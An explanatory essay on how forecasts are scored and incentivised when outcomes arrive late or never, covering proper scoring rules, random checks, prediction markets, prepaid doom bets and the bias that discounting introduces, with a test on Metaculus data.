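# Holding forecasters to account when outcomes come too late or never

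## How forecasts are scored once the outcome is known

In November 2017, the user jzima posted the question *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* on the forecasting website Metaculus. It closes on 2 January 2100. By October 2025, about 1,800 people had entered a probability, and the site's combined forecast was 1%. Metaculus scores its users for accuracy, but nearly everyone who answered this question will be dead before the site can score it, and if the answer is yes, nobody will be left to receive a score.

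Holding forecasters to account ordinarily requires waiting for the outcome. Somebody writes a question with a definite answer, and forecasters assign probabilities to the possible answers. Once the outcome is known, a formula turns each probability into a score, which may affect a forecaster's earnings, rank or just reputation. Meteorologists developed the first such formulas around 1950, and economists and psychologists later adopted them. The formulas work well when the outcome will be known soon, as with rain this afternoon or an election next month.

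Questions about human extinction weaken the incentives that scoring is meant to create in two ways, and both came up in the discussion under *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. First, the reward disappears if humanity goes extinct, which biases forecasts toward survival. One reader passed on half-joking advice from Metaculus to enter the lowest probability you can, because if humanity survives you collect the most points, and if it doesn't, no one will care. Second, the expected reward is too small to influence anyone in either direction. Another reader replied that the scheme was hardly worth the trouble, since the user would be dead by 2100, or Metaculus gone, or the points worthless to their owner. A third estimated a 6% chance that Metaculus still exists, a 1% chance that a given user is alive, and perhaps a 15% chance that such a user would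 still care, which together come to about one in ten thousand.

### Resolution, scores and calibration

A question is resolved when someone establishes its answer, and the forecasts on it can then be scored. This requires careful wording. Metaculus rejects "When will the United States collapse?" as too vague and gives, as a better example, a question about the country's score in the Freedom in the World report for 2050. Even careful wording sometimes fails. The site's administrators resolve a question as Ambiguous if the facts stay unclear and annul it if events overturn one of its assumptions, and in both cases nobody receives a score.

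The best-known score comes from Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that existing schemes tempted forecasters into "playing the system", since it is often easier to work out how a forecast will affect one's score than to work out the weather. His remedy, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives rain a 70% chance scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

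Brier added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain" together, so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are double the modern ones. In his worked example, it rained on three occasions out of ten, and the ten forecasts average 0.095 on the modern scale. A forecaster who had no skill at telling one occasion from another and said 30% every time would have scored 0.21.

The main alternative to the Brier score is the logarithmic score, the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. It is zero for a perfect forecast and negative otherwise, so higher is better. It differs from the Brier score mostly for probabilities near 0% or 100%. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* compares a forecast of 99% with one of 99.9%. If the event happens, the forecaster who said 99.9% scores about 0.009 higher; if it doesn't, she scores −6.9 instead of −4.6. Her Brier score in the second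 case would be 0.998 instead of 0.980, a much smaller difference. Good Judgment Open, another public forecasting site, uses the Brier score. Metaculus uses scores based on the logarithm because, it says, it wants to forecast consequential events with probabilities below 10% or above 90%. The choice of score matters for a question like extinction, where there is an important difference between 1% and 0.1%.

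Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of all the occasions on which a calibrated forecaster says 70%, the event follows on about 70%. Brier checked this on a series of 85 rain forecasts. When the forecasters gave a chance of 80% or more, it rained only half the time, so they knew something about the weather but were far too sure of it. Calibration alone is a low bar, though. The person who says 30% every time in a place where it rains on 30% of occasions has perfect calibration and is no help in deciding when to carry an umbrella. (Meteorologists have their own words for these things. ECMWF, the European weather centre, calls calibration "reliability" and uses "resolution" for how informative a set of forecasts is, which has nothing to do with the settling of a question.)

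### Why honesty gives the best expected score

Some plausible scoring formulas don't reward honesty. One such formula scores a forecaster by the probability she gave to the correct answer. Metaculus illustrates this with the question of whether a fair die will land on six. A forecaster who believes the chance is one in six expects a score of 0.72 if she reports that, but 0.80 if she reports 5%. Reporting zero would raise her expected score further, and in general she does best under this formula by rounding every belief to 0% or 100%.

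Squaring the error removes the temptation. Let *p* be the probability that the forecaster believes and *g* the one she reports. She thinks the event will happen with probability *p*, costing her (1 − *g*)², and fail to happen with probability 1 − *p*, costing her *g*². Her expected loss is

*L*(*g*) = *p*(1 − *g*)² + (1 − *p*)*g*².

The derivative with respect to *g* is −2*p*(1 − *g*) + 2(1 − *p*)*g*, which simplifies to 2(*g* − *p*). It is zero only at *g* = *p*, and because it is negative below that point and positive above, *g* = *p* gives the smallest loss. Multiplying out the expression shows a little more:

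*L*(*g*) = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*g* − *p*)².

The first term is the price of the world's uncertainty, which she pays however she reports. The second is the price of misreporting. For a forecaster who believes 70%:

| Report | Loss if it happens | Loss if it doesn't | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

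A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely but reports 90% can expect a better score seven times out of ten, but a worse score on average, because the other three scores are so much worse. The penalty shrinks as the report gets closer to the belief, however. Reporting 72% instead of 70% worsens the expected score by 0.0004, so a fairly small outside motive can outweigh it.

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster expects the best score by reporting what she believes. It is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit John McCarthy with the first clear statement of the idea, in 1956. The logarithmic score is proper. If a forecaster believes the probability of an event is *p* and reports *g*, her expected score is *p* ln *g* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *g*), and setting the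 derivative with respect to *g* to zero gives *g* = *p*.

The derivation assumes that the forecaster wants the best score on average. A forecaster who dislikes risk may report a probability closer to 50% to avoid a very bad score, and economists have designed payment schemes to correct for this.

### Markets that pay on outcomes

In a prediction market, traders buy and sell event contracts, and the prices imply probabilities without anyone having to state one. The Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026) describes the usual form, in which a "Yes" contract pays $1 if the event occurs before the contract expires and nothing otherwise, and a "No" contract does the reverse. If "Yes" trades at $0.60, people commonly read the price as a 60% chance that the event will occur.

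The price can be read as a probability because traders who disagree with it expect to profit by trading, and their trades move it toward what they believe. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if the event happens is priced at 60 cents. To a trader who believes the probability is 70%, it is worth 70 cents on average, so she has a reason to keep buying, which pushes the price up, until it reaches 70 cents or her money runs out. A trader who believes the probability is 50% buys "No" at 40 cents, which pushes the price down. When the contract resolves, money moves from whoever was wrong to whoever was right. In a market with few traders, the price may reflect little more than the last trader's opinion.

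Election prediction markets depend on somebody declaring a winner, and they are now large. Radde (2026), in *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket*, counted $2.7 billion in trades on that year's American elections across the two biggest exchanges, and about $3.1 billion already on the 2028 elections.

### What scoring is for

People want a score to encourage careful work as well as honesty. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, say that proper rules encourage a forecaster "to make careful assessments and to be honest", but a rule can reward honesty without paying enough for careful work. Suppose a client pays a forecaster $100 times one minus her Brier score. If she knows nothing about the question, she reports 50% and expects $75. An afternoon of reading would leave her at either 90% or 10%, with an expected Brier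 score of 0.09 and an expected payment of $91. The reading is therefore worth $16 to her. If she values her afternoon at $20, she will skip the reading and report 50%, which is honest but doesn't help the client.

A scoring rule can be proper and still direct forecasters' effort badly. Zvi Mowshowitz and Ross Rheingans-Yoo made this complaint about Metaculus' old points system, in a dispute covered by *Mantic Monday*, a forecasting column on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Everyone agreed that the points were proper. But on many questions a user gained points even for being as wrong as possible, so anyone collecting points had reason to enter a forecast whether or not they knew anything. Metaculus replaced the points as its main score in late 2023.

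Comparing forecasters' average scores on the same questions can show who forecasts better, but it takes a lot of questions. If each event has a true chance of 70%, and one forecaster always says 70% while another always says 60%, the worse forecaster still gets the better score on three questions in ten. The expected gap between their Brier scores is only 0.01 per question, and it takes roughly 340 independent questions before that gap is twice its standard error. The choice of scoring rule also matters, because two proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, as Waghmare and Ziegel point out.

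The Good Judgment Project, a tournament on geopolitical questions, ranked forecasters by score and named the top 2% "superforecasters". Ranking can give forecasters a reason to misreport their beliefs, however. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, illustrate this with two forecasters competing for one prize on one event. One believes the event has an 80% chance of happening, the other 90%. If both are honest, the first wins only when the event fails to happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she instead reports something above 90%, she wins whenever it does happen, which she thinks has an 80% chance. Real competitors reason like this. The winner of a 2017 contest to predict college basketball results later explained that he had modelled his rivals' likely entries as well as the games, then searched for the submission most likely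 to finish in the top five. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no fixed rule for picking a single winner makes honesty strictly the best policy, and they propose a lottery in which better scores give a higher chance of winning.

### The conditions for honest incentives

Even with payment in proportion to the score, the argument for honesty needs three things from the world.

Somebody has to observe the outcome, but it need not be certain in advance that anyone will. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, notes that a proper rule stays proper when the forecaster has only some chance of facing a score, because multiplying the whole expected loss by a constant does not move its minimum. A funder could ask for forecasts on whether ten studies will replicate and then repeat only one of them, chosen at random. However, the incentive to put in effort shrinks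 with the chance of a score. With a one-in-ten chance, the afternoon of reading is worth $1.60 instead of $16, and with the extinction question's one-in-ten-thousand chance, it is worth about a sixth of a cent.

The weight of the reward must also not depend on which outcome occurs. Suppose the score counts *w* times as much if the event happens as it does otherwise. The expected loss becomes *wp*(1 − *g*)² + (1 − *p*)*g*², and the report that minimises it is

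*g* = *wp* / (*wp* + 1 − *p*).

This equals *p* only when *w* is 1, unless the belief is exactly 0 or 1. If "yes" carries double weight, a forecaster who believes the chance is 70% does best by reporting 82%. The general result covers every strictly proper rule, and Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, trace it to a lemma that Dennis Lindley published in 1982. Unequal weights arise unintentionally. Old forecasts get far more public attention after a financial crash than after a quiet year. If an economist thinks a crash has a 5% chance and expects ten times the attention if it happens, her best report under the formula is 34%.

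Timing can also distort scores. Metaculus gives the example of whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030. A landing would settle the question as "yes" early, but it can be settled as "no" only at the deadline. Metaculus averages scores over the time a question is open, and if it stopped the average at the landing, the days before an early "yes" would count for too much. It therefore counts each remaining day as a score of zero. This corrects the average but doesn't remove the forecaster's preference for being rewarded sooner.

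Finally, the forecaster has to be there when the reward arrives, and still want it. Lehmann's example is a manager who asks an employee for the chance that the firm goes bankrupt next quarter and promises to pay her after the quarter ends. A bankrupt firm pays nobody, so the employee does best to answer zero whatever she thinks. In the formula, *w* is 0 and so is *g*. The joke about extinction works the same way. By contrast, a forecaster who expects to be dead by 2100 whichever answer proves correct has no incentive to skew her report or to think about it.

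When all three conditions hold, Lehmann considers scoring against the truth better than any scheme that compares forecasters with one another, because each forecaster then does best by reporting honestly, whatever the others report. Several kinds of proposal rely on known outcomes, and forecasting tournaments do so openly. Decision markets, which ask traders what would follow from each of several policies, need outcomes to determine payouts. Liability law gives a company a reason to estimate the harm its product might do, provided that the company is still solvent when the harm appears and a court can trace it. Developers who train AI systems to forecast can avoid the wait by rewarding a model for its score on questions that have already resolved, but this limits them to the kinds of question that resolve.

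## Ways an outcome can fail to settle a forecast

An outcome can fail to settle a forecast in at least five ways, and a remedy for one often does nothing for the others.

Some outcomes come too late. The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts whether various states would use nuclear or biological weapons within 25 years, and the last of the forecasts he collected came due only in 2026, two decades after his book on the project. Few people work hard for a reward that far off. Other outcomes can never be known, such as how many people lived in the Americas in 1491, because nobody counted them. Counterfactual questions, such as what unemployment would have been if a central bank had left interest rates alone, have no observable outcome because nobody took the action they ask about. Some questions are too vague to settle. One forecast from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would arrive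 between 1972 and 1988, but it didn't define "reliable". Some outcomes make the reward worthless, as bankruptcy does for an employee whose firm owes her the money.

Lehmann sorts such problems by who can see the answer and when, and arrives at four classes:

- Only the person reporting can ever see the answer, or nobody can within a useful time. He puts here a volunteer in a drug trial who says whether she has been drinking, experts who advise on the effects of a policy, and long-term forecasters.
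- The person asking will see the answer before long, as with next quarter's sales.
- The person reporting saw something that has since gone, as an eyewitness to a crime did.
- Seeing the answer makes the reward meaningless, as with the collapse of a firm or a global catastrophe.

This scheme does not cover vague questions, because their problem is the wording. It also groups long-term forecasts with forecasts of a policy's effects. A trust fund could in principle pay a long-term forecaster's grandchildren once the outcome is known, but the effects of a policy that a government rejected will never be known, so no fund could pay out on a forecast of them.

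In the bankruptcy case, an adviser who will be paid only if the firm survives should report zero risk whether she believes the risk is 2% or 60%, so the manager can't learn her belief from her report. Raising the fee gives her more reason to say zero. (A firm too poor to pay for the harm it might cause has a similar reason to ignore the risk.) The manager can solve the problem by leaving the fee with a bank that will pay the adviser whether or not the firm survives, but this can't work for forecasts of human extinction, because no bank would be left to pay the fee.

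### Rarely checked is not never checked

Often the outcome can be found, but finding it is expensive. A client who buys many forecasts can then check a few of them at random. Let *v* be the probability that the client checks a given report. If *v* depends on neither the report nor the outcome, honest reporting is still the forecaster's best strategy whenever *v* is above zero, because *v* only scales the expected loss. If *v* is zero, the forecaster has no such incentive to be honest.

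However, a small *v* reduces what a forecaster gains from research. At *v* = 1%, the afternoon of reading that was worth $16 to him is worth 16 cents. To restore the $16, the client has to multiply the payment by 1/*v*. For each report he checks, he then pays $10,000 times one minus the Brier score, instead of $100 times one minus the Brier score. His expected bill is still $91, which is 1% of $9,100. But the forecaster now earns nothing 99 times out of 100, and a risk-averse person may not accept those terms. There is also a limit to what clients can credibly promise. If *v* were one in a million, the stake would be $100 million per question.

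Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, worked out how often a teacher has to check when students grade one another's essays. If a teaching assistant also marks the essay, the student's reward depends on agreeing with the assistant; otherwise the student gets a flat reward. Suppose a student needs an extra reward of *c* to make up for the effort of grading carefully, and careful grading earns *d* more than careless grading when the essay is checked. If the teacher checks a fraction *v* of the essays, careful grading is worthwhile when *vd* exceeds *c*, so *v* has to be more than *c*/*d*. If *c* is $2 and *d* is $40, the teacher has to check just over 5% of the essays.

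Gao and colleagues examined schemes that reward students for agreeing with classmates. They prove that, under these schemes, the teacher needs at least as many checks as under the flat reward to make honest work the best outcome for the whole class. Students rewarded for agreement can all base their grades on something easy to see, such as the length of the essay. Later researchers measured the value of such schemes in other ways and got conflicting answers, which Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to reconcile in *Spot Check Equivalence*.

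SCORE, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, used rare checks on a large scale. It asked people to forecast whether published social science findings would hold up if the studies were repeated. Under the plan described in *Are replication rates the same across academic fields?* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2020), forecasters would assess about 3,000 claims, and other researchers would test about 5% of the programme's claims. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner and colleagues, 2026) reported completed replications for 164 of 3,900 sampled papers, or 4%, and about half of the findings tested held up. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) gives success rates of 76% and 78% for the two groups of human forecasters. The forecasters clearly had some ability to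 predict replication results, but these figures don't measure how much the prospect of a check motivated them.

SCORE drew its papers at random, but a replication also needed money, data and a willing specialist, so the replicated papers were not a purely random sample. Psychology supplied 24% of the papers and 35% of the completed replications, while education supplied 11% and 8%. A forecaster who knows that psychology papers are more likely to be tested will work harder on those, and still does best by reporting what she believes about both fields. But if she thinks that, among papers that look alike to her, the tested ones are more likely to hold up, her best report is the probability that a claim holds up given that somebody tests it. That probability is too high for the claims that nobody tests.

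### When the outcome decides who gets checked

Suppose the client checks with probability *v*₁ if the event happens and *v*₀ if it doesn't. This distorts reports just as unequal rewards do, with weight *w* = *v*₁/*v*₀, so a forecaster who believes *p* does best to report *wp* / (*wp* + 1 − *p*). For example, an engineer thinks a river has a 2% chance of flooding this year. The city holds an inquiry after every flood but reviews her forecast in only one of every fifty flood-free years. Her best report is about 50%. If the city never reviews flood-free years, her best report is 100%. Multiplying the stakes, which worked for random checks, doesn't correct this distortion because it leaves *v*₁/*v*₀ unchanged.

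Choosing which forecasts to check based on the probabilities reported also encourages forecasters to misreport. If a client pays only for forecasts above 50%, because those seem worth following up, a forecaster who believes the probability is 40% earns nothing by saying so and will say 51%.

Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, show how misleading it can be to judge forecasters only after extreme events. They simulated 10,000 outcomes and compared a forecaster who made the best possible use of her information with an "extremist" who had the same information but added 2.5 standard deviations to every forecast. Across all outcomes, the good forecaster's average squared error was 0.67 and the extremist's was 6.96. On the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist had the lower error, 1.61 against 2.12.

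Judging forecasts only after a striking event can have serious consequences for forecasters. After an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila in 2009, a court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public. The scientists were acquitted in 2015. It is hard to imagine a trial over their advice if there had been no earthquake. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) describes the opposite case, a doomsayer who predicts a financial crisis every year. People overlook his errors while the economy does well, and when a crisis comes he gets interviews and book sales. Tichy's remedy is to check calibration by grouping forecasts by their stated probability instead of by what happened, which requires keeping the forecasts from uneventful years too.

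### How little a quiet record teaches

Even a complete record says little about rare events. Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly risk of some catastrophe at 0.1% and another puts it at 1%. A year without the catastrophe had a probability of 0.999 according to the first and 0.99 according to the second, so each quiet year multiplies the odds in favour of the lower estimate by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009. The number of quiet years that would favour it by 10 to 1 is

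*n* = ln 10 / ln(0.999/0.99) ≈ 254.

Suppose one forecaster puts the annual risk of a catastrophe at 1% and another puts it at 0.1%. Thirty years without a catastrophe, most of a career, would favour the lower estimate by only 1.3 to 1, and it would take about 254 such years to favour it by 10 to 1. A single catastrophe would then favour the higher estimate by 10 to 1, cancelling the evidence from all 254 years. Even if the true risk is 1% a year, there is an 8% chance that 254 years will pass without a catastrophe.

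Pooling similar cases shortens the wait. If 254 dams fail independently, watching them all for a year provides as much evidence as watching one for 254 years. Pooling can't shorten the wait for risks to humanity as a whole, because there is only one case to watch.

### What became of old long-range forecasts

Scoring old long-range forecasts avoids the wait, but the results can still be hard to interpret. Muehlhauser (2017), then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, looked at 100 technology forecasts for the year 2000 that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had published in 1967. A panel of eight experts had judged about 45% of them accurate. Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates, which suggests that they were badly overconfident. But the judges disagreed with one another, especially about vague items such as "new techniques for keeping physically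 fit", and nobody had asked other experts in 1967 how likely they thought the same innovations were.

Two years later, in Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser reported on a wider search for the track record of forecasts made at least ten years ahead. He found it difficult to learn much of value from them, for seven reasons:

1. Many were too vague. Anyone can check a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. But a 1964 forecast of "general immunization" against bacterial and viral diseases might mean one universal vaccine or the wide use of several.
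2. Some were precise, but the data to check them were missing or unreliable. A forecast from 1967 gave the United States about 232 million people aged 14 and over by 2000. The evaluators found two sources, which disagreed, and one of them counted from age 15.
3. Forecasters seldom gave probabilities. Words are a poor replacement: before the Bay of Pigs invasion, President Kennedy's military chiefs gave the plan a "fair chance", and the man who wrote the phrase later said he had meant odds of 3 to 1 against.
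4. There was usually no baseline, such as a simple extrapolation of the trend, to separate hard forecasts from easy ones.
5. Incentives for accuracy were weak or unclear. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with the most prominent studies ever went back to check the forecasts.
6. Very few studies could show why some forecasts did better than others, for instance by assigning methods at random.
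7. The old exercises may not resemble the forecasts that a grantmaker needs. Tetlock wrote his questions with great care, whereas Open Philanthropy's staff wrote theirs quickly and often imprecisely.

A forecast cannot be scored if its wording is vague or the data are missing, and a scoring rule cannot be applied without a probability. The other reasons limit what anyone could learn from the scores.

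A study commissioned by Open Philanthropy tried to score at least 400 such forecasts by treating each one as a prediction of when something would first happen. This caused a problem with a 1975 forecast, which described the antennas that three deep-space stations would have in 1985. The study marked it wrong by 13 years because the stations already had those antennas in 1972.

Tetlock's project avoided most of these problems. His experts' probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by about 15 percentage points on questions one or two years ahead and by about 16 on longer ones, mostly three to five years ahead. Accuracy declined surprisingly little, but when he published the results in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had come due.

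### Disputed answers

Questions can be hard to settle even when the event is recent and traders have a lot of money at stake. In June 2026, a $345 million contract about a peace deal with Iran was stuck in dispute on the exchange Polymarket. The contract required a "permanent" peace, and it was unclear whether an interim agreement qualified (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*). The next month, *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) covered a lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's process for deciding what is true is open to manipulation.

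In such a market, traders have to forecast the ruling as well as the event. A trader may be 90% sure the fighting is over for good, but if she thinks the contract has only a 40% chance of resolving "Yes", it is worth 40 cents to her.

Some question writers accept this and name a judge in advance. One Metaculus question asked whether two companies would produce "fairly convincing evidence" of a new kind of nuclear reaction by the end of 2018. It named two people to decide, and three physicists to vote if the two disagreed. Muehlhauser thinks this approach could make almost any vague forecast precise, though it would often take too many resources to be practical. The forecast also becomes partly a forecast of the judges' psychology, and the judges have to be willing and able to rule when the time comes, which is hard to ensure over fifty years.

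*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) estimates that Metaculus has annulled about 8% of its questions, and that about 4% of the questions written by the paper's AI system needed annulment. The AI system's questions all came due within about three months. An expert reviewed 100 of them and found three that nobody could settle, one because a US government shutdown had halted data collection.

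Random annulments only lower *v*, so forecasters still have an incentive to report honestly. Annulments distort forecasts when the missing data and the answer have a common cause. Suppose a question asks whether a government will default on its debts, and it will be resolved using that government's own statistics. A default makes it more likely that the statistics stop and the forecast goes unscored, so the forecaster has a reason to report a lower probability of default than she believes.

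### Paying before the end of the world

When an outcome would destroy the reward for predicting it, the optimist can pay the pessimist in advance. The economist Bryan Caplan made such a bet in January 2017 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who fears that AI will wipe out humanity. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 at once, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control ends the world before 1 January 2030. Under the published terms, the world has not ended if biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth" (Caplan, 2017).

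Prepayment gives the pessimist something to gain from being right. If he values money equally now and in 2030 and has no other way to borrow, he should accept only if he thinks the chance of doom is above 50%, because he expects to repay less than $100 only above that threshold.

But people have other ways to borrow. Doubling $100 in 13 years takes a return of 5.5% a year above inflation, and Caplan called the deal primarily a bet that real interest rates would stay below that. Another economist, Scott Sumner, asked in the comments how it differed from any other loan, since nobody has to repay a mortgage after the end of the world either. The objection is strong, because the decision to accept can depend on a person's other loan options instead of his forecast. A pessimist who can borrow from a bank at 3% above inflation should turn Caplan down, since the bank offers the same $100 on better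 terms. Someone who needs a loan and can't find one below 10% should accept even if he expects the world to survive. Caplan's offer is also little evidence of what he believed, since he said he would have offered the same odds on the world ending from any cause, because he couldn't collect in that case anyway.

Yudkowsky warned against reading much into his bet with Caplan. He had lost two bets of several thousand dollars each in 2016, while Caplan kept winning, and he wanted to exploit Caplan's record by having him bet on the world's survival.

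In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) announced a second taker, Greg Colbourn, who received $250 and will owe $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world still exists on 1 January 2030. Doubling in under four years is roughly 20% a year, an expensive loan for anyone with good credit. Colbourn's acceptance is therefore better evidence of pessimism than Yudkowsky's, although the sum is small enough that he may have accepted to make a point in public. Caplan added that he had never met a believer in AI doom who was borrowing massively to enjoy the final years, as he thinks a sincere believer would. This is weaker evidence of insincerity than he suggests, because someone who thinks doom is 30% likely still has a 70% chance of having to repay the money.

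Accepting or refusing a bet gives at most a yes or no, but advance payments can also elicit a probability. Suppose a forecaster who reports a probability *g* of extinction receives $200 × (*g* − *g*²/2) now and repays $200 × *g* if humanity survives. If she believes the probability is *p*, her expected gain is

$200 × [(*g* − *g*²/2) − (1 − *p*)*g*] = $200 × (*pg* − *g*²/2),

which is largest at *g* = *p*. A report of 1% brings her $1.99 now and costs her $2 later, and a report of 50% brings her $75 and costs her $100.

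The rule is proper as long as the forecaster doesn't care when she gets the money. If she prefers to have it sooner, the rule offers her a cheap loan, and she can borrow more by reporting a higher extinction risk. Suppose repayment is 13 years away and she discounts later money by 2% a year. Even if she sees no risk of extinction, she does best by reporting 23%, or 27% if her discount rate is 2.5%. That half-point difference in the discount rate changes her report as much as six percentage points of extinction risk would, so a reader couldn't reliably tell from her report whether she thinks the risk is 0.1% or 1%.

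## How delay rewards dishonest forecasts

Delay weakens the incentive to work on a forecast, and it can also bias the forecast. The incentive weakens because people discount future money, valuing it less the later it arrives. At a discount rate of 5% a year, $1 due in 50 years is worth $1/1.05⁵⁰ today, or about 9 cents. If an afternoon of reading would raise a forecaster's payment in 50 years by $16, that increase is worth $1.40 to her today. If she values the afternoon at $10, the reading stops being worthwhile once the payment is more than about ten years away.

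She still has no reason to misreport if the payment arrives on the same day whichever answer proves right, because discounting then only scales her expected loss, as a rare check does. The client can restore the incentive by investing the money. At a return of 5%, $100 grows to $1,147 in 50 years, which is worth $100 today to a forecaster who discounts at 5% a year. This fails if her discount rate exceeds the return. At a discount rate of 10%, she values the $1,147 at just under $10.

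### When one answer can arrive early

The bias appears when one answer can be known sooner than the other. An election happens on a scheduled date, and until then nobody can score a forecast of the result. But if the question is whether an unscheduled event, such as a volcanic eruption, a war or a technological breakthrough, will happen before a deadline, "yes" can be confirmed as soon as the event happens, while "no" can't be confirmed until the deadline.

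Hoga and Lehmann use a best-of-three series between Alice and Bob to illustrate the problem. Alice has won the first game, so she can win the series in the second, but Bob can't win it before the third. A forecaster states the probability that Alice wins the series, and a client pays the forecaster according to her Brier score as soon as the series ends.

Let E[*X*] be the forecaster's true probability that Alice wins the series, and let P(early) be the probability that she does so in the second game. The forecaster is impatient, so a score after the second game matters 1 + *r* times as much to her as the same score after the third. An early win therefore has weight P(early)(1 + *r*) in her calculation, and a late win has weight E[*X*] − P(early). Adding the two gives her expected loss from reporting *G*:

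*L*(*G*) = (E[*X*] + P(early)*r*)(1 − *G*)² + (1 − E[*X*])*G*².

The derivative is zero where (E[*X*] + P(early)*r*)(1 − *G*) = (1 − E[*X*])*G*, and solving for *G* gives

*G* = (E[*X*] + P(early)*r*) / (1 + P(early)*r*).

Suppose she thinks Alice has a 50% chance of winning the series, including a 20% chance of winning it in the second game, and *r* is 0.5. Then her best report is *G* = (0.5 + 0.1)/(1 + 0.1), or about 54.5%. If *r* is 0.05, it is only 50.5%. If either *r* or P(early) is zero, she does best by telling the truth.

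If the same forecaster is asked about Bob instead, she does best by reporting 45.5%, because Bob can lose early but can't win early. Her two reports add up to 100%, so a client who checks them for consistency will find nothing wrong. When an event can either happen early or become impossible early, the direction of the bias is unclear. Hoga and Lehmann's example is whether a particular person will succeed a company's chief executive, which either an early appointment or the candidate's death would settle.

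The formula also shows that the error is limited, because impatience multiplies the forecaster's reported odds by 1 + *r* × P(early)/E[*X*], which is at most 1 + *r*. Suppose an event is equally likely in each of the next ten years, and she discounts at 5% a year. If she believes it has a 10% chance of happening by the deadline, her best report is about 12.5%. This error is modest for most purposes, but it grows with the horizon.

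Delay gives a forecaster an incentive to overstate the risk of disasters she expects to survive, because a failure can be observed sooner than a long period of safety. Hoga and Lehmann expect this incentive to affect forecasts of loan defaults, pandemics and engineering failures. If a disaster would wipe out her reward, she instead has an incentive to understate the risk.

### Forecasts of when something will happen

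Many long-range questions ask for a date instead of a yes or no. For each date *t*, the forecaster gives the probability that the event will have happened by then. A standard score for such forecasts, the continuous ranked probability score, applies Brier's idea to every date. It squares the gap between the stated probability and the truth (0 before the event and 1 afterwards), then adds up the squares over all the dates until the deadline. It is a proper score, and a client can calculate it as soon as the event happens.

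Let *T* be the date of the event, or the deadline if nothing has happened by then. Let *F*(*t*) be the probability that the forecaster truly assigns to the event happening by date *t*. She discounts continuously at rate *r*, so a score at date *T* has weight e^(−*rT*). Hoga and Lehmann prove that her best report is

*G*(*t*) = *F*(*t*) × E[e^(−*rT*) | *T* ≤ *t*] / E[e^(−*rT*)],

and that *G*(*t*) is at least as large as *F*(*t*) at every date. In words, she multiplies her true probability for each date by the average weight of a score that arrives by then, divided by the average weight of a score over all possible dates. Earlier scores have more weight, so the ratio is never below 1. She therefore does best by forecasting the event sooner than she expects it, and she also overstates the chance that it happens before the deadline at all.

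Discounting can greatly distort forecasts over long periods. Suppose a forecaster is sure that a technology will arrive within 50 years and thinks every date equally likely. Her honest forecast gives it a 20% chance of arriving within ten years and a 50% chance within 25. At a discount rate of 5%, her best report gives it a 43% chance within ten years and a 50% chance within about 12. As her discount rate grows without limit, her best report shifts all the probability to the earliest date she thinks possible.

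### The test on Metaculus

Hoga and Lehmann tested whether real forecasters behave like this, using 2,005 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, which awards points soon after an answer is known. They classified the questions by hand. For 775, the answer came on a scheduled date, as with control of the US Senate after the 2022 election. Another 798 asked about events that could be confirmed early but not ruled out early, such as whether President Macron would dissolve the French National Assembly before the end of his term. They set aside 197 questions for which the reverse was true and 235 that were ambiguous.

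Nobody can observe what a forecaster truly believes, so the researchers compared calibration on scheduled and unscheduled events. If impatience biases reports, forecasts should be too high for unscheduled events but not for scheduled ones. They restricted the comparison to 202 forecasters who had each answered at least 40 questions of both kinds. When these forecasters gave a 25% chance, scheduled events happened 23.2% of the time and unscheduled events 17.1%.

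The two kinds of question also differed in subject. Elections accounted for 25% of the forecasts on scheduled events and 3% of those on unscheduled ones, while technology accounted for 3% of the scheduled and 11% of the unscheduled. If people are too optimistic about technology, that alone could produce a gap. Hoga and Lehmann therefore used 80 subject labels to give more weight to forecasts whose subject was rare for that kind of event. They also compared each person's forecasts on scheduled events with the same person's forecasts on unscheduled ones, in case different people chose different questions.

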